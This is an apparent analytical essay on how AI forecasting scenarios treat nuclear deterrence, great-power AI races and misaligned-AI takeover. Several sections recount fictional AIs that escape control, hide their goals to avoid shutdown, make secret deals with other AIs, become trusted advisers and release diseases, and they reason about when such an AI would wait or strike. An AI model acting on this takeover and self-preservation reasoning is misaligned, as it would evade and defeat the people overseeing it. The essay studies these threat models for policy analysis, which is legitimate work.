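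The United States retaliates only against Iran's drones. The AIs then offer a settlement in which they divide up outer space, and governments sign a treaty that temporarily shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. As in *AI 2027*, the treaty is about AI, and the scenario doesn't describe what happens to the nuclear weapons. Decades later, the Chinese government falls and countries join a world government led by the United States. The scenario doesn't mention China's warheads here either.

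Steven writes in a note that the deal could just as plausibly have failed, in which case the AIs would have tried to take over and a world war would have followed. He chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model. In the AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo comments that the scenario's sequence of upheaval and grand treaty feels a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things often happen in the team's war games. He adds that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or "perhaps there really would have been WW3".

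## Do scenarios by other authors treat nuclear weapons differently?

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five possible futures. In one of them, China threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the United States stops its secret AI work, and the American president gives way. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president keeps racing despite similar threats.

Writers outside the AI Futures Project give nuclear weapons a smaller part. In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, the blogger L Rudolf L (2025) describes the US–China rivalry up to 2031 without mentioning nuclear weapons. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by the London AI company Conjecture, warns of a war between superpowers but says little about the weapons they would use.

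### The threat that works

Nuclear weapons matter in only one of the five scenarios in *The future of AI*, the web version of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* study. The study sorts the scenarios, each with two endings, by how fast AI improves and whether one developer or several control it. The think tank chose them partly for their variety, so that officials could test policies against very different futures. The one-in-five count therefore doesn't indicate how likely a nuclear crisis is.

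That scenario is called "Arms Race". In 2026 the American president sets up a secret project with the three leading AI companies, and only about 200 people know of it. China finds out, merges its own AI companies into a state consortium and steals American models in 2027. It catches up by June, but by early 2028 it is falling behind again because its infrastructure is weaker. In February an American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's main AI site and delays its work by a month.

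Özcan and colleagues describe a scenario in which the United States looks likely to have superhuman AI before 2029. They ask whether missile defences could then reliably stop intercontinental missiles, and whether cyberattacks and drone swarms could neutralise an arsenal before launch. They leave both questions open, but the possibility is enough to frighten China's president. In July he proposes that both countries pause military AI, and he links the offer to Taiwan. The United States refuses because nobody could verify the pause.

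In the ending called "Multipolar World", Chinese ships surround Taiwan a month later, and Washington gives them 72 hours to leave. China's president replies that he won't rule out nuclear action unless the United States halts its secret AI projects. The American president, unwilling to risk a catastrophe, agrees to add no new export restrictions on AI hardware, to stop targeting Chinese infrastructure, and to pause some military AI if China does the same. China lifts some tariffs and guarantees supplies of critical minerals. Auditors from other countries move into the main data centres and chip factories, and the truce survives several later crises, including threats of missile strikes.

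China's threat is believable because superhuman AI doesn't exist yet, so Chinese missiles can still reach American cities, and because China's president thinks he is about to lose everything. This fits Winter-Levy's view that contests between nuclear powers depend on which side is willing to run the greater risk. The settlement protects China's second-strike capability by slowing the technology that might defeat it, and neither country has to change its nuclear forces.

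But this scenario explains the president's decision about as little as *AI 2027* explains the opposite one. Özcan and colleagues write that he is unwilling to risk catastrophe, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that their president expects to make a deal before a war goes nuclear. A difference in China's threats might justify the two reactions. The threats are vague in *AI 2027*, but here they come during a blockade, when backing down would humiliate the Chinese president. Neither text makes that argument, though, and the two presidents could be swapped without changing much else in either story.

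### The warning that ends the story

The other ending, "Hot War", begins with a Chinese landing on Taiwan. Drone swarms sink aircraft carriers within hours. As the war turns against China, its president orders precision strikes on American data centres that run military AI, and several hit. The United States bombs data centres on the Chinese mainland. The story ends with the United States warning that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as "a first strike under nuclear protocol".

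The United States has just bombed data centres in China, apparently without expecting a nuclear reply, yet China could equally say that its own data centres are worth a nuclear war. The warning also uses "first strike" more broadly than usual, since the term normally refers to an attack on nuclear forces. The warning might be a bluff, or the American armed forces might now depend so heavily on data centres that losing them would be like being disarmed.

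Özcan and colleagues write that both countries have largely automated their command structures and that retaliatory strikes launch within seconds. They don't say whether this includes nuclear forces, though the ending depends on it. If AI systems control the nuclear weapons, one more missile aimed at a data centre could start a nuclear exchange before either president hears about it, whereas human control would give the two presidents a little time to think.

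The scenario should also have addressed nuclear weapons when it described a communications blackout early in the invasion. Chinese military units lose contact with one another, and minutes later thousands of American drones take off from hidden stores. A commander in Beijing would have to wonder whether this was an attack on the invasion force or the start of an attempt to disarm China, since both could look much the same at first.

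### The four scenarios without nuclear weapons

The fastest of the five scenarios, "Take-off", does not mention nuclear weapons. An American company releases an AI that could replace nearly every remote office worker in November 2028, and a Chinese company responds two months later with a set of superintelligent agents. By the end of 2029, both countries have factories that make tens of thousands of humanoid robots a month, and specialised military robots too. Generals would have reason to ask by then whether their nuclear-armed submarines were still safe.

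Nobody does, plausibly because the two countries are almost level, Chinese companies give away powerful models, and American officials have largely given up hope of a decisive advantage. Neither government therefore expects the other to disarm it next year. But in one ending, a "de facto global government" emerges by 2032, and Özcan and colleagues don't say what happens to national arsenals. In the other, AIs take over and China's leadership falls, with no mention of who controls its missiles.

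Leaving out nuclear weapons is easiest to defend in "Plateau", where AI progress stalls. Defence analysts there decide that AI won't bring a decisive military edge, so nuclear deterrence carries on as before.

In "Diplomacy", an AI copies itself out of a company's control in 2027, and the scare leads to international cooperation. One ending puts the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, in charge of enforcing an AI treaty, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the other ending, American officials think further progress could bring "decisive advantages" in a war over Taiwan within two years. The officials don't say whether they mean an advantage over China's navy or over its several hundred nuclear warheads, which would be very different.

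"Big AI" has no arms race, but it shows a kind of power that nuclear weapons can't counter. Three American companies control about 85% of the market for advanced AI. When the European Union tries to tighten its data rules, they threaten to cut back their services or leave, and after months of talks the EU weakens the rules. France, an EU member, has nuclear weapons, but it couldn't credibly threaten to use them over a software contract.

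### Superhuman software, slow hardware

*A History of the Future* has an unusual combination of fast progress in AI and slower progress in physical technology. By 2028 an AI has helped unify general relativity and quantum mechanics. By around 2030 AIs are incomprehensibly better than people at mathematics and coding, but long projects with unclear goals still need human direction. Nobody has found a way to turn that intelligence into sudden leaps in physical technology, and the American economy grows by only about 5% a year in 2031 and 2032.

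In L Rudolf L's scenario, China is about a year behind the United States in AI and two to three years behind in putting it to use, and the two countries increasingly dominate everyone else. They secretly break into each other's critical infrastructure, and each could do the other serious damage, but L Rudolf L doesn't describe either as close to being able to strike a decisive blow. China puts off the question of Taiwan until the mid-2030s, when it expects the United States to care less about the island because the United States will be making its own chips.

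A reader commented that nuclear war never seems to come up. The reader suggested that North Korea or Iran, with nothing to lose, might use nuclear weapons as a last chance to stop the two leading powers from pulling away. (Iran has no nuclear weapons today.)

In the story, North Korea buys an AI censorship system from China, which L Rudolf L describes as a step towards becoming a Chinese client state. North Korea's nuclear weapons are supposed to keep foreigners from overthrowing its government, but it lets a foreign supplier run the system that suppresses dissent. China could threaten the regime by withdrawing the system or quietly changing what it promotes. Russia sees the danger and replaces China's system with a worse one of its own.

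In the same scenario, AI can prove mathematically by 2028 that a program has no flaws, provided the processor works properly. The US government tries to keep the method from China, but open-source developers are only about six months behind. L Rudolf L's example is a pizza delivery system, but a government could also use the method on the software that carries launch orders. This would make hacking, the route Winter-Levy considers most plausible, much harder.

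A nuclear power would have to replace its old command software before proofs about code could help protect it. In *A History of the Future*, AI makes existing code easier to attack, and most successful hacks hit either carelessly made early AI-written products or neglected older systems. A nuclear power that kept its old command software because it had always worked might be in more danger than before. Proofs about code also don't make submarines harder to detect.

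Slow hardware gives nuclear powers time, but Beijing uses up much of it by deciding to wait. In late 2031 one company is shipping household robots at a rate of a million a year, and the industry's capacity is growing about fourfold annually. If that continued for three years, output would be 64 times larger by late 2034, when the Taiwan question was due to return. A country with that much robotic industry could build far more undersea sensors and interceptors than would be possible in 2031.

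One commenter thought that AI progress in the story seemed to slow down around 2030. L Rudolf L replied that AI research keeps accelerating, but a lack of raw intelligence no longer holds most things back. The commenter still expected robots to be multiplying about as fast as grass within a year or two, while L Rudolf L seemed to assume that their number would double about once a year for decades. The growth rate matters for deterrence because it determines how soon anyone could build what a disarming strike needs, including one against submarines.

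### When one factor decides everything

In Conjecture's model, AI is the one factor that overwhelmingly decides which states win. Once AI has automated most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves fastest, so its lead can only grow. It eventually gains a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else, unless it first loses control of its AI. Trailing superpowers that foresee this are likely to attack the leader's AI programme before it is too late, starting a "highly destructive" war.

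That war is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI alone decides everything, because the attacker has the worse AI and can still do terrible damage, presumably with nuclear weapons. The model can allow for this if military power matters only until the leader reaches its decisive advantage. But the term "decisive strategic advantage" only names the result and doesn't explain how the leader would stop a submarine from firing.

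The same difficulty affects what Conjecture says about middle powers, countries too weak to compete for superintelligence themselves. They might ally with a superpower and hope it wins, a strategy Conjecture calls the "Vassal's Wager". Conjecture says that even if their ally won, they would have "absolutely no recourse" against whatever it then did to them. Britain and France are presumably middle powers, and today they could retaliate with nuclear missiles launched from submarines. Conjecture's claim therefore requires those submarines to stop working as a deterrent.

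The research organisation Forethought gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It recommends that they maintain a nuclear second strike, along with factories, robots and chip production, but not try to build their own frontier AI. These assets would give them leverage when they later ask for a superintelligence that will refuse to overpower them. The advice makes sense only if second strikes still deter by the time of that negotiation.

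*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a LessWrong post, sketches several futures in which the main players are nuclear-armed states. In the one its author considers closest to *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, other nuclear powers discover that one of them is nearing a decisive advantage. The leader offers them token concessions. They underestimate the danger and hold back from serious sabotage, and the leader uses the extra months to gain that advantage. In a more cooperative future, the nuclear powers agree to do all frontier AI development in one data centre complex, under inspection.

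Nuclear weapons get their owners a few concessions in the first of these futures and a share in running the project in the second. A state that accepted the concessions might keep every warhead and still lose, because it would have given up its best chance to interfere while its threats were still believable.

### Does the pace of AI explain the difference?

The scenarios offer little support for two ways the speed of AI progress might help deterrence. Slow progress might give governments time to protect their arsenals. Very fast progress might also leave arsenals intact, at least for a while, because new software would arrive long before the hardware to attack them.

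| Scenario | Pace of AI | Gap between the leading countries | What happens with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Stalls around 2026 | Small | No mention |
| Big AI | Steady, with humans still overseeing AI | Large, in America's favour | No mention |
| Diplomacy | Fast, with limits on public releases | Unclear, since both sides keep secrets | No mention |
| Arms Race | Fast, with superhuman AI expected before 2029 | China catches up, then falls behind | Threats in both endings, but no use |
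| Take-off | Fastest, with superintelligence by early 2029 | About two months | No mention |
| *A History of the Future*, to 2031 | Fast software, slow hardware | About a year | No mention |
| Conjecture, fast case | AI automates AI research | Grows until one side wins | A "highly destructive" war is possible |
| Conjecture, slower case | Progress stalls before that point | Less predictable | New weapons might break mutual assured destruction |

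No government in these stories responds to AI by building more submarines or hiding its missiles better, and no one says that an arsenal survived because robots arrived late. *A History of the Future* comes closest to both ideas because it has provably secure software and slow factories, but L Rudolf L doesn't apply either to nuclear forces.

In Conjecture's slower case, AI stalls before it can automate AI research, but the risks still include weapons that could break mutual assured destruction. Defence analysts in "Plateau" look at a similar stall and decide that AI won't give anyone a decisive edge. The two texts therefore differ on the military effects of slow progress, and neither shows in detail how a weaker AI would find or disable a nuclear force.

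Whether a scenario includes nuclear threats seems to depend more on the gap between the leading countries than on the speed of AI progress. Nuclear threats appear in "Arms Race", where a government thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage, but not in "Take-off", where progress is faster and the two countries are nearly equal. A large gap isn't enough by itself. The United States has a large lead in "Big AI", but there are no nuclear threats because the lead is mostly commercial and neither government yet considers AI decisive in war. This pattern comes from a handful of stories, five of them by the same team, which may have put nuclear threats into "Arms Race" simply because arms races are expected to include them.

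Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development might make relations between nuclear powers more stable, because the danger comes largely from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments are more likely to miscalculate. Her paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. "Arms Race" fits her point about uncertainty well, because China makes its nuclear threat before anyone knows whether American AI could really disarm it. Faster development could still be dangerous, though, because China would have more reason to attack if the uncertainty ended with proof that its deterrent was about to fail.

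### Do security specialists write it differently?

Security specialists tend to trust deterrence more than AI specialists do. James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on why states go to war, argues in the Perry World House collection that AGI won't overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. He worries instead that it could put weapons of mass destruction in more hands and weaken social cohesion. Winter-Levy also doubts that AI will end deterrence outright. Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Conjecture, who come from the AI field, expect a large enough lead in AI to defeat any nuclear arsenal.

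The difference may come partly from what each group usually studies. AI forecasters have watched systems pass one supposed limit after another, so they are reluctant to assume that a superintelligence couldn't find a submarine. Scholars of nuclear strategy have watched states protect their weapons against every new threat for decades, and they expect that to continue. The forecasters can underestimate the defender, while the strategy scholars may be relying on a history in which no attacker was much smarter than its target.

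However, Fearon and Winter-Levy make arguments, and neither has written a dated scenario comparable to *AI 2027*. The division also has exceptions. Forethought works mainly on AI but advises countries to keep a second-strike capability, and Amodei wants democracies to strengthen theirs.

Conjecture and the Centre for Future Generations are both European, but Conjecture expects a decisive winner, while the Centre describes a standoff in which deterrence holds. Both also take an interest in countries other than the two superpowers. In "Arms Race", Russian gains in Ukraine revive a debate in 2027 about whether more European states need nuclear weapons, a subject missing from *AI 2027*.

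Özcan and colleagues then drop the subject. By 2029 in "Multipolar World", the EU has become the third major bloc, largely because it helps monitor the truce between the other two. It successfully argues that it can't inspect advanced AI without having some of its own. The scenario doesn't mention the French arsenal or whether Europe, which was debating the bomb two years earlier, has built more nuclear weapons.

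## Why do AI takeover stories go around nuclear arsenals?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly seize power openly in December 2027, but it waits. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. Humans still lead in physical capabilities and in "things like access to nuclear weapons", so a risky move might let them stop Agent-5 for good or set it back a long time.

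Few takeover stories give nuclear weapons much influence over the plot. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, usually wins without defeating a nuclear force. It earns people's trust, sets them against one another, spreads a disease, or waits until they depend on it. This could mean that nuclear weapons are useless against such an AI, or that they are dangerous enough to make it avoid confronting them.

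### Why Agent-5 waits

The main threat to Agent-5 is that humans could probably still "pull the plug" on its computers. Nuclear weapons are a backup in case that failed, though the footnote gives no target for them.

Agent-5's goal is to acquire the resources of outer space, and it would lose only a tiny fraction of them by waiting a few years. If, for example, the delay lost it a billionth of everything it could ever have, it should wait if doing so lowers its chance of permanent defeat by more than one in a billion. An AI that reasons this way will be deterred by a nuclear arsenal even if the arsenal probably wouldn't work.

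The wait lasts until mid-2030. In those two and a half years, people give factories, robots and a large role in the armed forces to Agent-5 and its successor. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that December 2027 was probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. So nuclear weapons help to delay the attack, but the humans don't know they have extra time and use it in ways that worsen their position.

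### Four accounts of a takeover

The accounts differ in how the AI gains power. *AI 2027* and Shulman both mention ways to hunt nuclear submarines, but the takeover does not depend on those methods in either account.

| Account | How the AI gains power | What happens to the arsenals |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Becomes a trusted adviser, enters the armed forces, makes a deal with the Chinese AI, then releases a disease | Nobody uses them, and their fate is left out |
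| Clymer's story | Turns human powers against each other, then uses disease | They threaten the other country, not the AI |
| The Sable story | Hides, spreads, then releases a disease that leaves machines running | No mention in SuperSummary's retelling |
| Shulman, patient version | Lets people build robot industries and armies that it secretly controls | The automated forces stop obeying orders |
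| Shulman, early version | Threatens people with disease and bargains with governments | It answers nuclear threats with its own, and may help its allies find hidden weapons |

In Joshua Clymer's 2025 story, a misaligned AI escapes its developer's control, helps bring about a war between the United States and China, and uses disease against the weakened survivors. The war keeps each government's weapons and attention on the other. But starting a war between nuclear powers puts the AI's own hardware at great risk, since a full nuclear exchange would destroy many of the data centres and power stations it runs on. The AI needs the war to distract both governments without escalating that far. Until it can do without human industry, it benefits if nuclear deterrence between humans holds.

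Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). SuperSummary's study guide to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells its story about an AI called Sable, which is not yet superintelligent when it escapes. Sable spreads through the companies that use it and gathers money and human helpers. About five months after its release, its main concern is rival AIs rather than any army. It looks for a way to weaken human control without destroying the technology it still needs, and chooses a disease.

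Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead. People have devoted every available AI chip to Sable-mini, a smaller model that Sable secretly designed, because it can work out treatments for individual patients. Robots fill the jobs of the dead. A president who bombed the data centres at this point would destroy the treatments along with the AI. A president would also have no obvious reason to bomb them, because the authorities have arrested a human researcher for the outbreak.

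Yudkowsky and Soares present these details as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction. They compare humanity to someone playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. Anybody can foresee that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can foresee its moves. The comparison is fair for most of the story, but it leaves out that a nuclear power, unlike a losing chess player, could destroy much of what both sides need. That might be a terrible choice, but anyone who predicts the outcome has to explain why nobody makes it.

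Shulman describes several routes to takeover in his 2023 discussion with Patel. In one, nobody notices that the AIs have taken over the computers meant to supervise them, and he expects people to keep building robots and weapons that those AIs control. The takeover could then amount to a largely automated military not carrying out its government's order. It isn't clear whether this would extend to nuclear forces, which can operate without robots, but the robots could overpower the people who run them.

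Shulman also considers an AI that acts early, perhaps to avoid discovery. If it could threaten to kill most of humanity with a disease, he says, it would be "playing at the level of the superpowers" in mutually assured destruction. Governments that planned to bomb its servers would have to weigh their own citizens' lives. Patel objects that a government should accept enormous losses rather than hand the future to an AI. Shulman replies that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true, and that they would also be hoping to catch up later.

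An AI without nuclear weapons could also seek protection from a government that has them. Shulman imagines an AI offering technology to countries that are behind in AI, in exchange for servers and factories. His examples are North Korea, China and Russia, all of which have nuclear weapons. He doesn't dwell on this, but the United States would have to risk a nuclear war to bomb a data centre in North Korea.

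Shulman compared this with the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which a small force with better technology won over local groups who disliked the empire, and those groups did most of the fighting. The Spanish later subjugated these allies too. Patel hoped that even China and Russia wouldn't be foolish enough to make such a bargain with an AI. Shulman answered that each government would worry that if it refused, a rival might accept.

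### What a nuclear threat needs

Deterrence works on an attacker that its victim can identify and that values something it could lose. It also needs somebody on the victim's side who is willing to fire. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the attacker's side of this:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that a first strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the loss from making the attempt itself. V* is the minimum prize value that makes attacking worthwhile. A credible second strike makes π small and D enormous, so no realistic prize is big enough.

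The formula is about states, but it also shows what changes when the attacker is an AI. Here π is the chance that the AI seizes power before humans can destroy it, and I is 1. The table compares two attackers, one that would lose 100 if it failed and one that would lose 1.

| Chance of success | Prize needed if failure costs 100 | Prize needed if failure costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 102 | 3 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 1.2 |
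| 99% | 2 | 1 |

An attacker with a lot to lose should wait until its odds are excellent, as Agent-5 does, while one with little to lose will accept even odds for a small prize.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which column describes a misaligned AI. Shulman gives a reason to choose the right-hand column. Training constantly creates and deletes copies of an AI, so the goals that survive training may not include much concern for any single copy. He thinks a group of AIs might accept the destruction of nearly all its members if a few survived somewhere with the equipment to rebuild. Threats to cities would not matter to the group, because it has no citizens of its own and may not care about anyone else's.

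The formula also assumes that a state that doesn't attack will survive, and a misaligned AI can't assume that about itself. If its developers discovered what it wanted, they would probably retrain it or shut it down, even if it hadn't attacked anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this a security dilemma, in which humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. An AI might also expect a newer model to replace it, which Shulman mentions as a reason for some AIs to act sooner than they would like.

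Nuclear threats restrain Russia partly because Russia can go on existing if it doesn't attack. An AI that people would delete anyway has no such option, which is a deeper problem for deterrence than its lack of cities. Threatening to destroy it gives it a reason to hide its goals and very little reason to give them up. To change that, humans would have to offer it something for behaving well, and it would have to believe them.

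### What an early AI could lose

The argument so far leaves out the AI's hardware. The AI runs on chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and people know where most of those buildings are. Shulman himself says that the number of giant server farms is limited and that a takeover would be most vulnerable in its earliest phase, which is his main reason for expecting secrecy.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines the broader hope that people will have bargaining power over AI because it depends on what they supply. In its model, humans affect the AI by supplying things such as labour and chips and by harming its interests, without needing to negotiate openly. Bombing would be an extreme form of such harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists data centres and chip supply chains among the targets that countries might attack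 to hold back a rival's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making this kind of sabotage a basis for deterrence between states. A government could hit the same targets to stop an AI of its own.

Strategists would call this deterrence by denial, because the government is threatening to make the takeover fail rather than to punish the AI by destroying something it loves. This could work even on an AI that doesn't fear death, provided it cares about getting something done. Agent-5 fits this description well, since its worry is that humans might permanently stop it.

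The less hardware an AI needs, the less bombing could achieve. Shulman discusses a model that takes up 80 terabytes, on chips that hold 80 gigabytes each. One copy would need about 1,000 chips to fit into memory, which is far too many for a home gaming computer but few enough for a small data centre. Sable's developer tests it on 200,000 chips, and after its escape its central copy runs on 2,000, or 1% as many. Bombing the biggest sites would destroy most of the capacity of an AI like Sable, but might miss the central copy that gives the orders.

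An AI that isn't running can also survive on ordinary hard disks, which are cheap and easy to hide, so bombing might stop it for years without erasing it. Chip factories are harder to replace, but destroying them would leave the existing chips working. Such an attack would limit the AI's growth more than its present abilities, so it would work best before the AI had spread.

The AI also becomes less dependent on humans over time. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) starts with humans who can impose credible sanctions on a superintelligence, then weakens their position in steps. First the AI becomes too strong to sanction but still has rivals competing for what humans produce. Then it has no rivals, and finally it has no long-term stake in humanity's future. Threats of destruction belong to the opening stage, when humans can still impose sanctions, so a misaligned AI has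 a strong reason to avoid provoking them until that stage has passed.

Most of these targets don't require nuclear weapons. Ordinary bombs can wreck a power line or a chip factory, and an engineer with access to the site can do it more cheaply. Nuclear weapons would help mainly if the AI had spread over most of the world, or if conventional forces no longer worked.

Michael Vermeer examines that extreme case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND. He defines a rogue AI as one operating outside human control. He considers exploding nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids over a wide area. He sets aside direct strikes on computing and power sites because they would be hard to carry out worldwide.

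Vermeer finds the option very unattractive. A global effect would probably take hundreds of detonations, and he estimates that covering just a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The United States has 1,770 deployed warheads, so the number needed may be a smaller obstacle than the uncertain damage. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, and buildings would shield much of it, perhaps including the data centres. The pulse could also cripple the power and communications that people needed to fight the AI, while the AI recovered from backups.

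### Who would give the order, and against what?

Before people could use nuclear weapons against an AI, they would have to recognize in time that it was the enemy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that experts disagree about whether people would be likely to detect a misaligned AI before it was in control. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, people get a warning about Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and they keep using the model.

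RAND has tested how American officials might handle a more obvious attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which current and former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were happening around the world. At first nobody knew who was responsible.

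If China was responsible for the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. But if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They couldn't easily do both, so an AI that made its attack look Chinese could lead them to target the country whose help they needed most.

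In the second half, a week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then because the agents had spread so widely. The agents were also hard to threaten because they didn't communicate and nobody knew their goals. By mid-2028, *AI 2027*'s Agent-5 thinks about 200 times faster than a person, so a week of human uncertainty would give it almost four years of thinking time.

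The exercise was still easier than most takeover stories in one respect, because the AI killed people in public before it had won. Agent-5 avoids doing anything that would prompt a meeting like the one in the exercise. If Sable's actions prompted one, it would probably begin with a suspect already under arrest.

OpenBrain's computers are in a network of sites across the United States, so even if the president did know, a strike would mean bombing American soil, probably near American towns. A president would surely try cutting the power first. Agent-5's location is no secret, at least early on. It is protected because the people who control the bombs are in the same country and regard it as their most valuable possession.

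If copies of the AI were running abroad, the president might have to strike an ally or a nuclear-armed rival. Vermeer warns that even detonations in space, meant only for the AI, would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike to other governments unless the United States had convinced them otherwise. Those governments might retaliate, so the president would need their trust just when an AI with access to communications had the most to gain from destroying it.

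The command system would also have to be trustworthy. Nuclear missiles can launch without advanced AI, and an AI might never break into the system that carries the launch order. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally fail to do so in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario about competing AIs. But a president decides whether to fire using reports from satellites, intelligence agencies and advisers. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is on its way to becoming a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. In that role, it could prevent a launch by making sure that nobody wants to order one.

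This is a practical reason to keep warning and communications separate from the AI systems that governments use for everything else. According to Smith and colleagues, players in the RAND exercise also discussed measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was, including stronger cyber defences for military command, control and communications. Those defences would make the information a president receives more believable, even if it still didn't show whom to attack.

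Survivors who wanted to retaliate might not know whom to attack. In *AI 2027*, some of the sailors who briefly outlive the disease may have nuclear missiles, but any sealed orders on board presumably assume an enemy country, and people in every country are dying. The crews might guess that the AI was responsible and aim at its factories, which by then cover large areas of land and sea, but they would have to work that out before the drones reached them.

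### Weak as a defence, but still a constraint

Stopping the AI means overcoming all of these obstacles, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people recognise the AI as an enemy in time, a 30% chance that leaders then agree to a strike, and a 50% chance that the strike works. The overall chance of stopping the AI would be 7.5%, which is too low for a government to rely on. These figures are invented, and the real ones could be much higher or lower.

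An AI facing the same odds might still be careful. A chance of about one in thirteen of losing everything is far too high for Agent-5 if it can lower the risk by waiting. Even if the arsenals are a poor defence for humans, they give the AI a reason to stay hidden, keep people cooperative and build up its own industry before it attacks. All of this takes time, which gives people more chances to notice what it is doing.

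Nuclear weapons only partly explain why the AI in these stories waits. Agent-5's first concern is being unplugged, and Shulman's is the server farms, which conventional bombs can destroy. If every warhead disappeared in December 2027, Agent-5 would probably still wait. The wider constraint is that people still control the physical world. Nuclear weapons are the most destructive part of that control but also one of the least usable, because using them could harm humans as much as the AI.

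The stories are also limited as evidence because their authors can choose an easy path to takeover. Shulman said he deliberately emphasised methods that need less new technology, since listeners doubt the more exotic ones. An AI that can win by gaining trust or spreading disease doesn't need to search the oceans for submarines, so its choice reveals little about whether it could find them. The stories therefore don't support Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. If anything, they suggest that a disarming strike is a hard way to win and that an AI would choose an easier one.

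An AI's need to keep human industry intact wouldn't last forever. Shulman imagines remote sites with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy from almost nothing. He calls this a very extreme technological demand, given the huge supply chains behind today's chips. But nuclear weapons would no longer deter an AI that had such sites, and it could start a nuclear war itself that would destroy the people who owned them.

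## How do nuclear powers that are losing the AI race react?

In the scenarios, a nuclear power that is behind in AI usually offers the leader a deal or tries to steal or disrupt its AI. Some threaten nuclear war, but none carries out the threat. Real governments that feared for their nuclear deterrents have mostly built more weapons and different kinds of weapons, a response that few of the scenarios describe.

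### Five reactions compared

| Reaction | Where it appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's essays | Rivals accept the leader's terms because they can't win |
| Bargaining | Both endings of *AI 2027*, "Arms Race", *AI 2040* | The leader turns down China's first offers, except in *AI 2040* |
| Sabotage | *AI 2027*, "Arms Race" | The leader's attacks hurt China |
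| Military action | "Hot War", Conjecture's model | A war over Taiwan and data centres, or between superpowers generally |
| Nuclear threat | The slowdown ending, "Multipolar World", the AI Futures Project's story about competing AIs | One president gambles that it won't come to nuclear war, one gives way, and one listens to an AI that urges caution |

Governments in the stories rarely submit knowingly. In the slowdown ending, China signs a treaty without knowing its real terms. In one of the futures described on LessWrong, other nuclear powers accept token concessions because they underestimate the leader. Only the two essayists expect a rival to accept the winner's terms knowing that it has lost, and both recommend offering such a deal.

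Bargaining tends to fail because a state's offers improve as its position weakens, when the leader has less need of them. In the race ending, China makes its most generous offer when it is three months behind, and the Americans see no reason to stop. In "Multipolar World", China gets a pause only after adding a nuclear threat.

In *AI 2027*, sabotage helps the leader more than the trailing power. By February 2028, American cyberattacks are slowing China's AI research by 40%, and hundreds of thousands of AI agents are looking for ways to disrupt the Chinese site's chip supply, power and staff. China attacks too, but does less damage. If better AI makes better hackers, a trailing power's cyberattacks will become less effective as it falls further behind, and it may turn to cruder methods. When Chinese officials discuss their options in August 2027, even the doves suggest breaking into an American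 data centre to steal a model, while the hawks want to move against Taiwan.

### Russia and the smaller arsenals

Nearly every scenario about a nuclear-armed rival focuses on China, although Russia has far more nuclear weapons and much weaker AI. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, Russia holds 73% of the stockpiled warheads outside the United States, and China holds 10%.

In *AI 2027*, Russia joins other countries in calling for a pause in October 2027. In the slowdown ending, it reappears in February 2028, when it is openly resentful and hints at "strategic countermeasures". The story never specifies what these are or whether Russia takes them. Two years later, countries, presumably including Russia, are joining a world government under obvious American control.

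The Kremlin has used similar language before. In November 2011 President Dmitry Medvedev listed countermeasures to American plans for missile defences in Europe. Russia would make its missiles better at getting past the defences, prepare ways to disable their information and control networks, and, if necessary, station short-range missiles in Kaliningrad, next to Poland. If the Russia of 2028 means something similar, it is promising to protect its deterrent rather than to attack.

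The plot also has a gap here. China loses because its own superintelligence betrays it, but Russia has no superintelligence of its own to do the same. Its missiles could still reach American data centres, and the secret bargain between the American and Chinese AIs gives it nothing. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a rival's AI projects, because it can't otherwise compete. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

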